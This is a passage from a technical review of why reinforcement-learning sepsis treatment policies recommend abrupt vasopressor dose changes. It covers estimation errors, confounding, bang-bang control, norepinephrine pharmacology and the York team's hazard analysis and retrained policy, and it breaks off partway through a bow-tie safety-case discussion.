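Suppose that 80% of patients in a state survive whichever dose they receive. With rewards of +15 for survival and −15 for death, every dose has a true value of 9. Doctors gave the usual dose to 400 patients, so its estimated value will be close to 9. They gave a much higher dose to only five. There is a 33% chance that all five survived, which would give the higher dose an estimated value of 15. If doctors tried three unusual doses on five patients each, there is about a 70% chance that all five patients survived on at least one of them. The program would then recommend that dose to everyone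 in the state.

According to Park and colleagues, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a version of this argument in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, an early critique of the AI Clinician. In severely ill patients, the usual treatments have consistently low rewards because many of these patients die. Rarer treatments can have high but unreliable reward estimates, so the program may learn to recommend them. If the rare dose with the highest estimate is very large in one state and zero in the next, the recommended dose jumps between them.

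As Liu and colleagues point out, an offline program cannot correct the mistake by trying the unusual dose. The error can also spread, because an inflated value in one state raises the values of the doses that lead to that state. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* notes that this can make an action look best even when it is clearly worse than the alternatives. Such an error could produce a sudden dose change that appears to have a large benefit, unlike a change caused by a near-tie.

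Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician by pointing to its filter on rare decisions, which the 2017 network lacked. In two-thirds of the AI Clinician's states, doctors had often chosen the recommended action, so overestimation is a less convincing explanation there. However, "often" means more than 5% of the time, which can be very few patients in a small state.

Wanjari tested a direct remedy by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a combination of state and action was far from others in the data. If unfamiliar doses were making the policy depart from doctors' practice, the penalty should have brought it closer. Instead, agreement with doctors fell from 68.7% to 64.2%, and the average gap between its vasopressor doses and the doctors' rose slightly. This is weak evidence against the explanation because, even without the penalty, the method already avoided estimating values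 for untried actions.

### Sicker patients receive more drug

Doctors give vasopressors mainly to very ill patients, and very ill patients often die. When a program compares treated and untreated patients without fully accounting for severity, the drug can appear harmful. Statisticians call this *confounding*. The invented figures below show how this could happen in a state that mixes 800 mildly ill and 200 severely ill patients.

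| | Top dose | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 40 patients, 2 deaths (5%) | 760 patients, 38 deaths (5%) |
| Severely ill | 160 patients, 48 deaths (30%) | 40 patients, 20 deaths (50%) |
| Everyone in the state | 200 patients, 50 deaths (25%) | 800 patients, 58 deaths (7%) |

The drug makes no difference to the mildly ill and saves many of the severely ill. But for the state as a whole, mortality is more than three times as high with the drug, so the policy recommends none. If a neighbouring state contains only severely ill patients, with 30% mortality with the drug and 50% without it, the policy recommends the top dose there. A patient whose blood pressure falls just enough to move them into that state goes from no drug to the maximum dose.

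Liu and colleagues found this kind of mixing in MIMIC-III. They grouped patients into states by their measurements and treatment history. In many of the states where septic shock was most common, doctors had given much more vasopressor to patients in shock than to others in the same state, so the doctors must have been responding to something that the state did not capture. When the researchers gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, patients within each state became more alike and the difference in doses shrank. They concluded that mixed states bias a policy towards too little treatment. They did not count sudden dose changes, so it is still an inference that mixed states cause them.

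Other studies do not show a consistent bias towards less drug. The York policy recommended vasopressors far more often than doctors gave them. Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' policy under off-policy evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues explained in response that the evaluation of a no-drug policy counts only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that if the AI Clinician had the same bias, it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends higher vasopressor doses than doctors do on average.

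Confounding can also make vasopressors look more beneficial than they are. Nanayakkara and colleagues' policy consistently recommended them for patients close to death, but doctors gave them only about 40% of the time, and less in the last ten hours. The researchers noted that families and doctors often agree to stop intensive treatment, a decision the training data did not record. When patients die soon after vasopressors are stopped, a program could wrongly treat stopping them as the cause of death. If vasopressors look too harmful in moderately ill patients and too beneficial in dying ones, a small deterioration could cause an even larger change in the recommended dose.

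### When the best dose is always an extreme

Even a perfectly accurate policy, free of estimation errors and confounding, can recommend sudden dose changes. Engineers have known since the 1950s and 1960s that the best way to control some systems is to switch between extreme settings, which they call *bang-bang control*. For example, a driver who wants to get from one traffic light to the next as fast as possible should accelerate fully and then brake fully.

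Suppose that in some state the value of a dose d between 0 and 1 is 8 + m × d. Because this is a straight line, no dose in between is better than both 0 and 1. The best dose is 1 if m is positive and 0 if m is negative. If a slight change in the patient's condition moves m from −0.01 to 0.01, the best dose jumps from none to the maximum.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out the general conditions. They consider a system whose state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where a is the action and lies between −1 and 1. The reward is r(s) − c(a), where c(a) is the cost of the action. At each moment the best action is the one that maximises

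p × g(s) × a − c(a)

Here p is the value of a small change in the state. If there is no penalty on actions, this expression is a straight line in a, so the best action is at one end of the allowed range. A penalty equal to the size of the action produces a policy that switches between the two extremes and zero, while a penalty equal to its square generally allows values in between.

Because a drug dose cannot be negative, a penalty proportional to the dose only changes the slope of the line. If the penalty is k × d, the best dose is still either none or the maximum, and the policy switches when m passes k instead of zero. A proportional penalty on vasopressor use might therefore reduce the total amount of drug without stopping the jumps. With a squared penalty, k × d², the best dose is m/(2k), up to the maximum. If k is 0.05, a rise in m from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the dose from 0.1 to 0.2.

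Seyde and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run or balancing a pole on a cart. They restricted several standard learning methods, which normally choose actions from a continuous range, to the minimum and maximum. In most tasks the restricted policies did about as well as the originals. Even the unrestricted policies often chose extremes. In a task that penalised actions, one policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and very small ones to keep it balanced.

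Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the sepsis results. The derivation assumes that an action's effect is proportional to its size and that the controller can act continuously. But doubling a vasopressor dose need not double its effect, and the York policy chooses a dose only every four hours. Fang and colleagues did find a pattern consistent with bang-bang control. In the continuous-dose policy they examined, 99% of the doses above 0.75 were also above 0.9, compared with about 75% for the doctors' doses. Overestimated values for very high doses could also bunch doses at the top of the range like this.

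### Experiments that change one thing at a time

The best way to separate these causes is to change only one part of a system and count the sudden dose changes. No published experiment seems to do this for all the causes, but some studies come close.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained a deep Q-network similar to the 2017 system on data from 7,956 patients with sepsis. Their standard version made hourly decisions, and its state included the total amount of each treatment given so far. They then changed one design choice at a time and compared how often the policies recommended each of the 25 actions.

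Removing the treatment history had the clearest effect. The policy then recommended a vasopressor at every time point, often at a high dose. The researchers argued that if overtreatment causes harm that builds up over time, a program without the treatment history will underestimate that harm. The result shows that leaving recent doses out of the state can change a policy greatly, but not that it causes sudden dose changes, since a policy that always recommended the top dose would never change the dose. Using four-hour bins also made vasopressor recommendations 40% more frequent.

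Lu and colleagues also trained the same network several times from different random starting points. The policies had similar estimated values but recommended noticeably different vasopressor doses. The researchers concluded that the program cannot determine which policy is best. This is the strongest evidence in sepsis that very different doses can have almost equal estimated values, although it compares whole policies, not successive doses for one patient.

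When Lu and colleagues replaced a short-term reward with one based on survival and the patient's condition at the end of the stay, the policies became more aggressive and varied more between random starts. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) compared two rewards for a policy that sets hourly doses of painkillers and sedatives, using the same method and records of 47,144 intensive care stays for both. One policy learned only to reduce pain, while the other also had a penalty, weighted ten times as heavily as pain, for death within 30 days of discharge.

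The researchers then measured how closely each patient's actual doses matched each policy. Patients were more likely to die the closer their doses were to the pain-only policy (correlation 0.119), and less likely to die the closer their doses were to the other policy (correlation −0.316). For patients with more long-term illnesses, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids, while the other recommended fewer and relied more on the sedative propofol.

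The result shows that a policy can behave very differently when its designers add something the reward had left out. It is weaker evidence that the second policy is safer, because a policy that recommends the doses healthier patients usually receive will match the treatment of patients who are more likely to survive anyway. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and call their findings preliminary. They did not penalise dose changes in either reward, and they did not count sudden changes.

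The York team counted the sudden dose changes, and the number of patients affected fell from 756 under the original policy to 170 under the modified one. This is good evidence that the original policy recommended so many jumps partly because its reward did not discourage them. But a penalty on change would reduce jumps whatever caused them, so we cannot tell from this result whether they came from near-ties, overestimated doses, confounding or bang-bang control.

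For each jump, researchers could use the York code to compare the Q-value of the new dose with the Q-value of keeping the old one. If the differences were mostly tiny, near-ties would be the likely cause. If they were large, researchers could then check how many patients in a similar condition had received the new dose. They could also retrain the network from several random starts. A jump that appeared in only one version would probably be noise, while one that appeared in all of them would more likely come from the data or the reward.

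## What a sudden dose change does to a patient

Norepinephrine acts and wears off within minutes, so a large change in the dose soon becomes a large change in blood pressure. Knowledge of the resulting harm comes from pharmacology, product information and studies of ordinary treatment. The sepsis studies described so far tested their policies on past records, and none reports an injury to a patient from a learned policy. The harms in this section are therefore inferences about what would happen if someone followed a policy's recommendation to change the dose suddenly.

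### How quickly norepinephrine wears off

A drug's *half-life* is the time in which its concentration in the blood falls by half. Pfizer's *LEVOPHED (norepinephrine bitartrate) injection, for intravenous use*, the US prescribing information for one brand of norepinephrine, lists an average half-life of about 2.4 minutes. In patients with septic shock or serious injuries, the measured half-life was about 2 minutes in the less severely ill and nearly 7 minutes in the sickest.

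If the half-life is h minutes, the fraction of the drug that remains t minutes after the infusion stops is (1/2)^(t/h). With a half-life of 2 minutes, 10 minutes is five half-lives, which leaves 1/32 of the drug, or about 3%. The table applies the formula to a patient whose infusion stops at 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the median of the highest dose level in the York grid. The figures in brackets are the steady infusion rates that would keep the same amount of drug in the blood.

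| Minutes after stopping | Half-life of 2 minutes | Half-life of 6.8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (0.786) | 100% (0.786) |
| 2 | 50% (0.393) | 82% (0.641) |
| 6 | 12.5% (0.098) | 54% (0.426) |
| 10 | 3% (0.025) | 36% (0.284) |
| 30 | almost none | 5% (0.037) |

Six minutes after the infusion stops, a patient who depended on the highest dose has only as much drug left in the blood as a dose of about 0.1 would maintain. If the half-life is 6.8 minutes, this takes about twenty minutes. Both times are short compared with a four-hour bin. Pfizer also says that the effect on blood pressure ends one to two minutes after the infusion stops. That probably describes patients on modest doses, because a patient who was receiving 0.786 still has at least half of the drug in the blood after two minutes. When the dose is increased, the new infusion rate takes about five minutes to reach its full effect.

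Intravenous fluid wears off far more slowly than a vasopressor. In *Interactions between the volume effects of hydroxyethyl starch 130/0.4 and Ringer´s acetate*, Hahn, Bergek and colleagues found that the extra blood volume from a starch solution had a half-life of about two hours. The half-life for Ringer's acetate, a salt solution, was 24% shorter, or roughly an hour and a half. At that rate, about 93% of the extra volume remains ten minutes after the drip stops. In *Fast versus slow infusion of 20% albumin*, volunteers quickly received a concentrated solution of albumin, a blood protein. Their plasma volume peaked at 16.1% above normal and was still 4.5% above normal at six hours. Shock and low blood pressure slow the loss of fluid further, according to *Principles of fluid management and stewardship in septic shock*. Because fluid wears off more slowly, Jia and colleagues looked for sudden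 changes in the vasopressor and not in the fluid.

### Lowering the dose

If a patient in septic shock stops receiving norepinephrine while still needing it, the blood vessels widen and blood pressure drops. Jeon, Song and colleagues (2018) explain in *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* that an organ can be injured once the pressure falls below the level it needs for an adequate blood supply. The York team's hazard analysis lists stroke, kidney failure and heart attack as possible results.

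Hospira's *Noradrenaline (Norepinephrine) 1 mg/ml Concentrate for Solution for Infusion* (2024), the UK product information for the same drug under its British name, tells staff to reduce the infusion gradually because abrupt withdrawal can cause acute low blood pressure. It also warns that long treatment with a strong vasopressor may reduce plasma volume, so blood pressure may fall again when the drug stops. Pfizer therefore advises giving fluid while the dose comes down. On the York grid, moving from action 4 to either action 0 or action 20 withdraws the highest vasopressor dose, but action 0 gives no fluid and action 20 gives the most. Both moves count equally in the York count, although the move to action 0 is probably more dangerous.

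Even gradual withdrawal of norepinephrine often lowers blood pressure too far. Jeon and colleagues ran a trial in Seoul with 78 patients who were recovering from septic shock and receiving both norepinephrine and vasopressin, another vasopressor. All had been stable for at least two hours on norepinephrine at 0.3. The researchers randomly chose which drug to withdraw first, and lowered norepinephrine by 0.1 an hour. Mean arterial pressure fell below 65 millimetres of mercury in 68.4% of the patients who came off norepinephrine first, compared with 22.5% of those who came off vasopressin first. When patients in the second group then came off norepinephrine, 64.5% had low pressure too.

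Michels and Trevisol (2019), in *Weaning order of vasoactive drugs*, objected that blood pressure seemed to fall mainly when the norepinephrine dose was already low, when doctors usually reduce it more slowly. Jeon, Song and Suh (2019), in *Response to “Weaning order of vasoactive drugs”*, acknowledged the concern that rapid reduction could have affected the result. In a second reply, *Response to “Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors”* (2019), they accepted that vasopressin's longer half-life may help prevent a rebound fall in pressure. Both explanations suggest that the speed of withdrawal matters, but the trial compared the order in which the drugs were withdrawn, not the speed.

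The trial also gives a reason to doubt that a policy trained only on survival would learn to avoid low blood pressure. In the group where low blood pressure was less common at the first step, 57.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.2% in the other group. The order of withdrawal may have had nothing to do with the deaths, because the trial was small and more patients in the group with higher mortality needed a ventilator. But a program that learned from these 78 patients and counted only survival would have favoured the order that caused more low blood pressure at the first step.

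Doctors usually stop norepinephrine from a very low dose. *Association Between Vasopressor Discontinuation Sequence and Clinical Outcomes in Septic Shock* (Jin, Wu and Wang, 2026) studied 187 patients in MIMIC-IV who had received both norepinephrine and vasopressin. In those who came off norepinephrine first, the median final dose was 0.03. A policy that goes from the top level to no drug stops from a dose 26 times as high. Even after doctors stopped from such low doses, 73.3% of the patients had at least one pressure reading below 65 in the next 24 hours, and 43.5% had two consecutive low readings within an hour. These patients had been extremely ill, so stopping the drug may not have caused every low reading. Jin and colleagues also note that several earlier analyses found more low pressure after stopping vasopressin first, the opposite of the Seoul result.

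There is no agreed speed for withdrawing a vasopressor. According to Jin and colleagues, the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines cover which vasopressor to choose and how to increase treatment, but evidence on the order of withdrawal is still limited. *Vasopressor-Sparing Strategies in Patients with Shock*, a review of 143 studies, found only four randomized trials on withdrawal. *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* reports that doctors usually choose the rate by experience. The study tested a pump that adjusted the dose automatically. Patients on the pump came off norepinephrine sooner and received less of it than those under manual control. Faster withdrawal can therefore be acceptable if the controller keeps responding to the patient, which a policy that decides every four hours cannot do.

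### Raising the dose

Staff *titrate* norepinephrine, meaning they change the dose a little, watch the blood pressure and adjust the dose again if necessary. For a 70-kilogram adult, Hospira recommends a starting rate equivalent to about 0.1 to 0.19, followed by steps of 0.05 to 0.1. Pfizer tells staff to check the pressure every two minutes until it reaches the desired level, then every five minutes. Jia and colleagues point out that nurses usually make these adjustments at the bedside, following more general instructions from doctors.

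Small steps are necessary because patients differ greatly in how much they need, and nobody knows the right dose in advance. Suppose a patient's pressure is 54 and a dose of 0.15 would bring it to 65. A nurse who starts at 0.1 and adds 0.05 will reach the target and stop. A policy that goes straight to 0.786 gives about five times the necessary dose, and nobody can see the effect of 0.15 before the dose exceeds it. Reaching 0.786 in steps of 0.1 would take eight steps, with a chance to stop after each one.

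Too much norepinephrine narrows the blood vessels and raises blood pressure to a dangerous level. The heart then has to pump against greater resistance, and a reflex slows it down, so it may pump less blood despite the high pressure. Hospira's list of overdose symptoms includes violent headache, chest pain and fluid in the lungs. Very high pressure can also cause a stroke. Norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm by raising the amount of calcium inside cells, and Pfizer warns that rhythm disturbances are more likely when the blood contains too little oxygen or too much carbon dioxide. Many patients with severe sepsis have trouble breathing, so they may be at particular risk.

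Most of these harms depend on how far the dose exceeds the patient's need, not directly on how fast it rose. A dose of 0.786 is not always excessive, since half of the patients in the Seoul trial needed at least 0.68 at some point and a quarter needed 1.2 or more. A patient who needs 0.786 may come to no harm from reaching it quickly, and one who no longer needs the drug may tolerate an abrupt stop. But staff usually find out which patients these are by changing the dose gradually and watching what happens, which they can't do when the dose jumps in either direction.

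### Insulin infusions and heart pumps

Other treatments have different safe rates of change. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and patients in intensive care often receive it through a vein. It leaves the blood within minutes, but its effect lasts longer, so glucose can keep falling after a nurse reduces the rate. If a policy raises the rate too far, glucose may fall low enough to cause seizures, coma or death. A sedated patient cannot report early symptoms such as shaking and confusion, so staff depend on regular blood tests. The largest safe increase depends partly on how soon the next test will be.

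A sudden reduction in insulin is usually less urgent, because glucose takes time to rise. But in people whose bodies make no insulin, stopping it can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood within hours. The two infusions can also interact. Pfizer warns that norepinephrine makes the body less sensitive to insulin and raises blood glucose. If a policy suddenly stops norepinephrine and nobody adjusts the insulin, the insulin dose may then be too high.

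A mechanical heart pump helps a heart that is too weak to pump enough blood on its own. There is no drug to wear off, so when staff turn the pump down, the flow through it drops within seconds and the heart has to make up the difference immediately. If it cannot, blood pressure falls and the organs lose part of their blood supply. Doctors therefore reduce the support one level at a time and check how well the heart copes before going further. Turning the pump up too far is also dangerous, because strong suction can pull the heart wall against the inlet and block the flow.

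### When a large change is right

Some emergencies call for an abrupt change. If a patient has received too much norepinephrine, Hospira and Pfizer tell staff to stop it rather than reduce it gradually. Hospira also tells them to stop the infusion if the drug leaks out of the vein, because the leaked drug can kill the surrounding tissue. If someone set a pump to 0.8 instead of 0.08, a rule that limited every reduction to 0.1 an hour would keep the patient above the intended dose for more than seven hours.

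Starting treatment too slowly can also be harmful. *icu norepinephrine load*, the registry entry for an observational study by the French hospital CHU de Nîmes, mentions research linking delays in starting vasopressors to higher mortality in septic shock. This evidence is weak because it may be confounded, but few doctors would want a safety rule to hold back treatment from a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

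Careful titration can also reach a high dose within four hours. If each step of 0.1 takes five minutes to have its full effect, eight steps take about 40 minutes. Under the slower Seoul protocol, staff raised norepinephrine by 0.02 every five minutes once patients were on 0.3. At that pace, going from no drug to 0.786 would take about three and a quarter hours. A rule against any rise from level 0 to level 4 between neighbouring four-hour bins would therefore forbid some ordinary, gradual treatment.

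The same protocol lowered the dose much more slowly than it raised it. Staff reduced the dose to 0.3 in steps of 0.02, kept it there for at least two hours and then took off 0.1 an hour. Starting from 0.786, this would take about seven hours, so a drop from level 4 to no drug between neighbouring bins is harder to explain as careful practice than a rise of the same size. A count that separated rises from falls would therefore be more informative than the York measure. Jia and colleagues did not report how many of the 57 patients whose doctors made the largest change had a rise, or how many were in an emergency, so we cannot infer from the doctors' 2.6% how often a safe policy should make such a change.

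## Changing the sepsis policy and arguing that it is safe

In 2020, Jia and colleagues retrained the sepsis policy to discourage sudden dose changes. The number of test patients with a jump between no drug and the highest dose fell from 756 to 170. A year later, they included the retrained policy in a wider safety analysis. They started from what can go wrong when a hospital gives a vasopressor, traced those problems to possible causes, and ended with a structured argument that the risk is under control.

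### Finding hazards with guidewords

The York team looked for hazards with SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). SHARD adapts a method from the chemical industry, where engineers ask how each flow through a plant could depart from the design. The analysts ask the same about each flow of information, using five guidewords: *omission* (something intended does not happen), *commission* (something unintended happens), *early*, *late* and *incorrect*.

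Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers applied the guidewords to the delivery of vasopressors. They listed six hazards:

| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | The patient receives no vasopressor |
| Commission | The patient receives an unnecessary vasopressor |
| Incorrect | The patient receives the wrong vasopressor |
| Incorrect | The patient receives the wrong dose |
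| Incorrect | The dose changes suddenly |
| Late | The vasopressor is delayed |

They left out *early* because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressor treatment helps. A wrong dose and a sudden change have separate entries because two consecutive doses may each suit the patient's condition at the time, but the jump between them may still cause harm.

The analysis covers the planned workflow, in which the doctor chooses a dose, sees the program's recommendation and makes the final decision before a nurse gives the drugs. Asking the doctor to choose first lets researchers measure how far the program's advice shifts the dose. If trials built enough confidence in the program, the team would stop asking doctors to choose first. That would remove a safeguard, since a doctor who has already settled on 0.135 is more likely to notice that 0.786 is much higher.

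### Nineteen possible causes

SHARD works backwards through the workflow. If a patient's dose drops suddenly, the nurse may have made a mistake or followed the doctor's decision. The doctor may have followed the program, which may have had wrong data or a design flaw. The team listed 19 causes for a sudden change of dose. The last column gives the safety requirement the team wrote in response.

| No. | Cause | Where it arises | Requirement |
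|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kink in the line | Giving the drug | |
| 2 | Pump failure | Giving the drug | |
| 3 | Line not connected to the patient | Giving the drug | |
| 4 | Drug not added, so the bag contains only saline | Giving the drug | |
| 5 | Nurse prepares the wrong dose | Giving the drug | |
| 6 | Nurse adjusts the dose inappropriately | Giving the drug | |
| 7 | Doctor does not check the current dose | Final decision | |
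| 8 | Doctor's own initial dose is a sharp change | Final decision | |
| **9** | **Program recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it** | **Model and final decision** | |
| **10** | **Inputs do not represent the patient well enough** | **Model** | **R1** |
| **11** | **Reward is too coarse** | **Model** | **R2** |
| **12** | **Cost function is unsuitable** | **Model** | **R3** |
| **13** | **Training settings are poorly tuned** | **Model** | **R4** |
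| **14** | **Training data are unsuitable** | **Model** | **R5** |
| 15 | Data corruption | Input data | |
| 16 | Staff enter another patient's data | Input data | |
| 17 | Staff enter wrong values, such as the wrong units | Input data | |
| 18 | Test results belong to another patient | Input data | |
| 19 | Test results are wrong | Input data | |

Causes 10 to 14 are in the model itself. They can produce a bad recommendation, but in this workflow it affects the patient only if a doctor accepts it. Cause 9 is a doctor accepting a bad recommendation, and the team's example is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. The data errors in causes 15 to 19 also act through the program's recommendations, so the effect of more than half of the listed causes depends on what the doctor does with the advice.

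The full analysis is in Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), which lists 21 causes because it treats sudden drops and sudden rises separately. The shorter list merges drops with rises in two cases, when the doctor's own initial dose is a sharp change and when the doctor accepts a sharp change from the program. This hides the fact that causes 1 to 4 appear only under sudden drops in the thesis, so equipment faults mainly threaten patients with low blood pressure, while model failures can cause either a drop or a rise.

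The list omits the 25-action grid and the four-hour time bins, although both affect how large a change the policy recommends. Jia explains that no bin length is the right one. The team chose four hours because it is long enough for the dose to change and because it allowed a comparison with the 2017 network. These are sensible research reasons, but they don't show that four hours is safe.

### Six requirements for the model

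Jia and colleagues then wrote requirements for the part of the workflow that they controlled, the program's recommendation:

- **R0:** Sudden changes in the recommended dose must be close to clinician practice.
- **R1:** The inputs must contain enough information to control sudden changes.
- **R2:** The reward must recognise the desired clinical outcome.
- **R3:** The cost function must penalise hazardous behaviour.
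- **R4:** The team must tune the training settings on separate validation data.
- **R5:** The team must select patients by recognised criteria for sepsis.

R0 states the result the team wanted, and R1 to R5 are meant to bring it about, but the original network shows that satisfying them may not be enough. The team described the network's inputs, reward, cost function, tuning and patient selection as satisfying R1 to R5, and remarked that one could infer from this that the network also satisfied R0. When they tested that inference by counting dose changes, they found jumps in 35% of patients.

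R1 to R3 rely on words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", so a researcher can judge the original cost function appropriate before the count and inappropriate after it, without any change in the requirement. R0 at least refers to something researchers can count, though it sets no number.

### The two alterations

The team returned to R1 and R3. To improve the inputs, they added the relative change in vasopressor dose, meaning the difference between the current step's dose and the previous step's. The original 47 inputs, listed in the thesis, already included the maximum vasopressor dose over four hours. With both numbers, the network can distinguish a patient who has been on 0.27 for eight hours from one whose dose has just risen to 0.27.

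The list does not specify which four hours the dose covers. If it covers the four hours before the decision, a doctor would have the same information. If it covers the hours that the decision is about, the network receives the dose the doctor chose, and the new feature also shows how much the doctor changed it. A policy could then appear to recommend steady doses on past records partly because it follows the doctor, which it could not do in a hospital, where nobody has chosen the dose yet.

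The other alteration was a penalty in the cost function, also called the loss. This is the number that training tries to make as small as possible, and it is separate from the reward. The full loss is

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ · max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − Q_thresh, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

where

Q_target = r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′; θ); θ′)

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, and θ′ for those in its second copy.
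- E means the average over recorded steps.
- Argmax picks out the action with the largest Q-value.
- Q_thresh is 20, the limit beyond which the 2017 network already penalised Q-values.
- V_change is the vasopressor dose that the network recommends minus the dose in the previous step.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The first term is ordinary Q-learning, which moves each Q-value towards its target, and the last term is new. If a patient was on no drug and the network recommends level 4, V_change is 0.786, which is 0.036 above the threshold, so the loss rises by 0.036 × λ₂. With λ₂ at 1, an error of 0.19 in one Q-value would add the same amount. A move from level 1 to level 4 adds nothing, because its V_change of 0.746 is below the threshold. Neither paper gives a value for λ₂, so readers cannot tell how heavily the team penalised a jump.

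If the previous dose is the doctor's, as seems likely, the penalty limits how far each recommendation departs from what the patient was receiving, but it does not directly limit the change between consecutive recommendations. This may account for some of the 170 patients who still had a jump.

### Can the penalty steer training?

The formula raises a mathematical problem. Training improves the network in many tiny steps. At each step, the program calculates how a slight change in each of the network's numbers would affect the loss, then adjusts the numbers to lower the loss. A penalty can guide this process only if it changes gradually as the numbers change.

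Suppose a patient is on no drug, and the network assigns a Q-value of 8.00 to giving no drug and 8.03 to giving the top dose. It recommends the top dose, so the penalty is 0.036 × λ₂. If training lowers the top dose's Q-value to 8.02 or 8.01, the recommendation and the penalty stay the same. Once the Q-value falls below 8.00, the recommendation switches and the whole penalty disappears. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't push training toward the switch.

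The argmax inside Q_target does not cause this problem because training treats the target as a fixed number and adjusts only the estimate compared with it. V_change has no such estimate, so if the team implemented the formula exactly as printed, the penalty would raise the reported loss but would not change what the network learned from each step.

There are at least three ways in which the penalty could still have worked:

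- *The program may have penalised the Q-value directly.* Jia and colleagues describe the term as one that penalises "the output Q-values" when the dose jumps. Multiplying the penalty by the Q-value of the recommended action would give training a direction, although the printed formula does not include this step.
- *The program may have replaced the single recommended dose with a weighted average.* Giving each dose a weight that rises with its Q-value makes the average change smoothly. For a patient on no drug, however, the average would exceed 0.75 only if the top dose had at least 93% of the weight. The penalty would miss jumps that come from near-ties.
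- *The penalty may have helped the team choose between networks.* The thesis says that they tried several training settings and kept the best according to the validation error. If that error included the penalty, they would have favoured networks with fewer jumps, even if the penalty did not guide training within any one of them.

The team's published code should show which of these applies, if any. The results give only indirect evidence, which is that the modified policy has a much lower estimated value than the original. An extra input should not in principle make the best available policy worse, because the network can ignore it. One would expect a large fall if the penalty had stopped the policy from choosing actions with high estimated values. But the two training runs may also have simply produced different policies, as Lu and colleagues found when they retrained a similar network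 from different random starts.

A penalty in the reward avoids the problem. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) describes later work on the AI Clinician, in which researchers subtracted points for dangerous doses. If the penalty for a recorded jump in dose is one point, the target for that action falls by one point, and ordinary Q-learning lowers its Q-value. However, the penalty applies only to jumps in the records, where they are rare, so the program has to generalize from them to other patients.

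Neither York paper reports testing the two alterations separately. That would require four versions of the network: one with both alterations, one with only the new input, one with only the penalty, and one with neither. Training each version from several random starts would show how much of the difference between them was due to chance. Without these tests, the results support the combined change but not the claim that either alteration is an effective safety control on its own.

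### Fewer jumps, less vasopressor and a lower estimated value

The modified policy made far fewer sudden changes in the same 2,160 test patients:

| | Doctors | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
| Share of time with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The number of patients with a jump fell by 77.5%, probably in part because the policy used vasopressors less. If jumps had fallen only in proportion to vasopressor use, about 477 patients would still have had one. Only 170 did, so the policy also seems to have given steadier doses to the patients it treated.

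It is less certain how much steadier the new policy is. The team trained and tested it with nearly the same threshold, which makes the test easier to pass. The 2020 paper calls the new recommendations much smoother, but gives exact figures only for changes above the threshold. Counts of changes above 0.5 would include every move into or out of level 4, and would show whether the policy had stopped recommending large changes or shifted to slightly smaller ones.

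Modifying the policy lowered its estimated value from 10.9 to 8.07. Its estimated improvement over the doctors fell from 3.74 points to 0.91, a loss of about three quarters. Survival is worth 30 points more than death, so if these gains came entirely from survival, the original policy would save roughly 12 more patients per 100 than the doctors did, and the modified policy about three more.

Such estimates are uncertain, and the comparison between these three may be biased because the learned policies and the doctors were scored differently. Jia explains that the team scored the learned policies by fitting a model of how patients respond to treatment, using it to predict what would happen when a policy departed from the doctor's dose, and adding up the predicted rewards. The doctors' score is the average of the rewards in the records. If the model overestimates rewards, it raises the scores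 of both learned policies but not the doctors' score. Running the doctors' own doses through the model would show how large this error is.

The loss of value may therefore be smaller than it looks. If part of the original policy's score came from rarely tried doses that happened to go well, that part of the loss isn't real. The reward also leaves out brief harms, so avoiding them doesn't raise the modified policy's score. On the other hand, some of the jumps that it no longer recommends may have been right for patients who were deteriorating quickly. The papers report one version of the modified policy. Versions with different values of λ₂ would show how much estimated benefit is lost with each further reduction in jumps.

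### Is 7.87% close to clinician practice?

Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy met R0, which is hard to accept on an ordinary reading of the requirement. The policy recommended a jump for about three times as many patients as the doctors did, a difference far too large to be chance in a group of 2,160. Even a lenient limit of twice the doctors' rate would have allowed jumps for only 114 patients.

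In favor of the team's conclusion, the modification removed most of the excess jumps. The original policy had 699 more patients with a jump than the doctors did, and the modified policy had 113 more, so the excess fell by 84%. This achieved the thesis's stated aim of bringing the rate "closer to the clinician policy". But R0 is a stronger requirement, that sudden changes be close to practice, and the team had not said in advance how close would be enough.

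A numerical limit would improve the requirement but would not be enough by itself. A policy could recommend jumps for exactly 57 patients, but for the wrong ones. To compare the policy properly with clinician practice, doctors would need to review the 170 patients and judge whether a rapid change was justified for each one.

### From a bow-tie diagram to a safety case

The York team brought its analysis together in two linked *bow-tie diagrams*, which it drew with AdvoCATE, a NASA tool. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event at its centre, possible causes on the left, consequences on the right, and barriers along the lines between them. One diagram centres on the program recommending a sudden dose change, and the other on a patient receiving one.

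Cause 12, an unsuitable cost function, runs through both diagrams as follows:

1. The cost function fails to discourage sudden changes.
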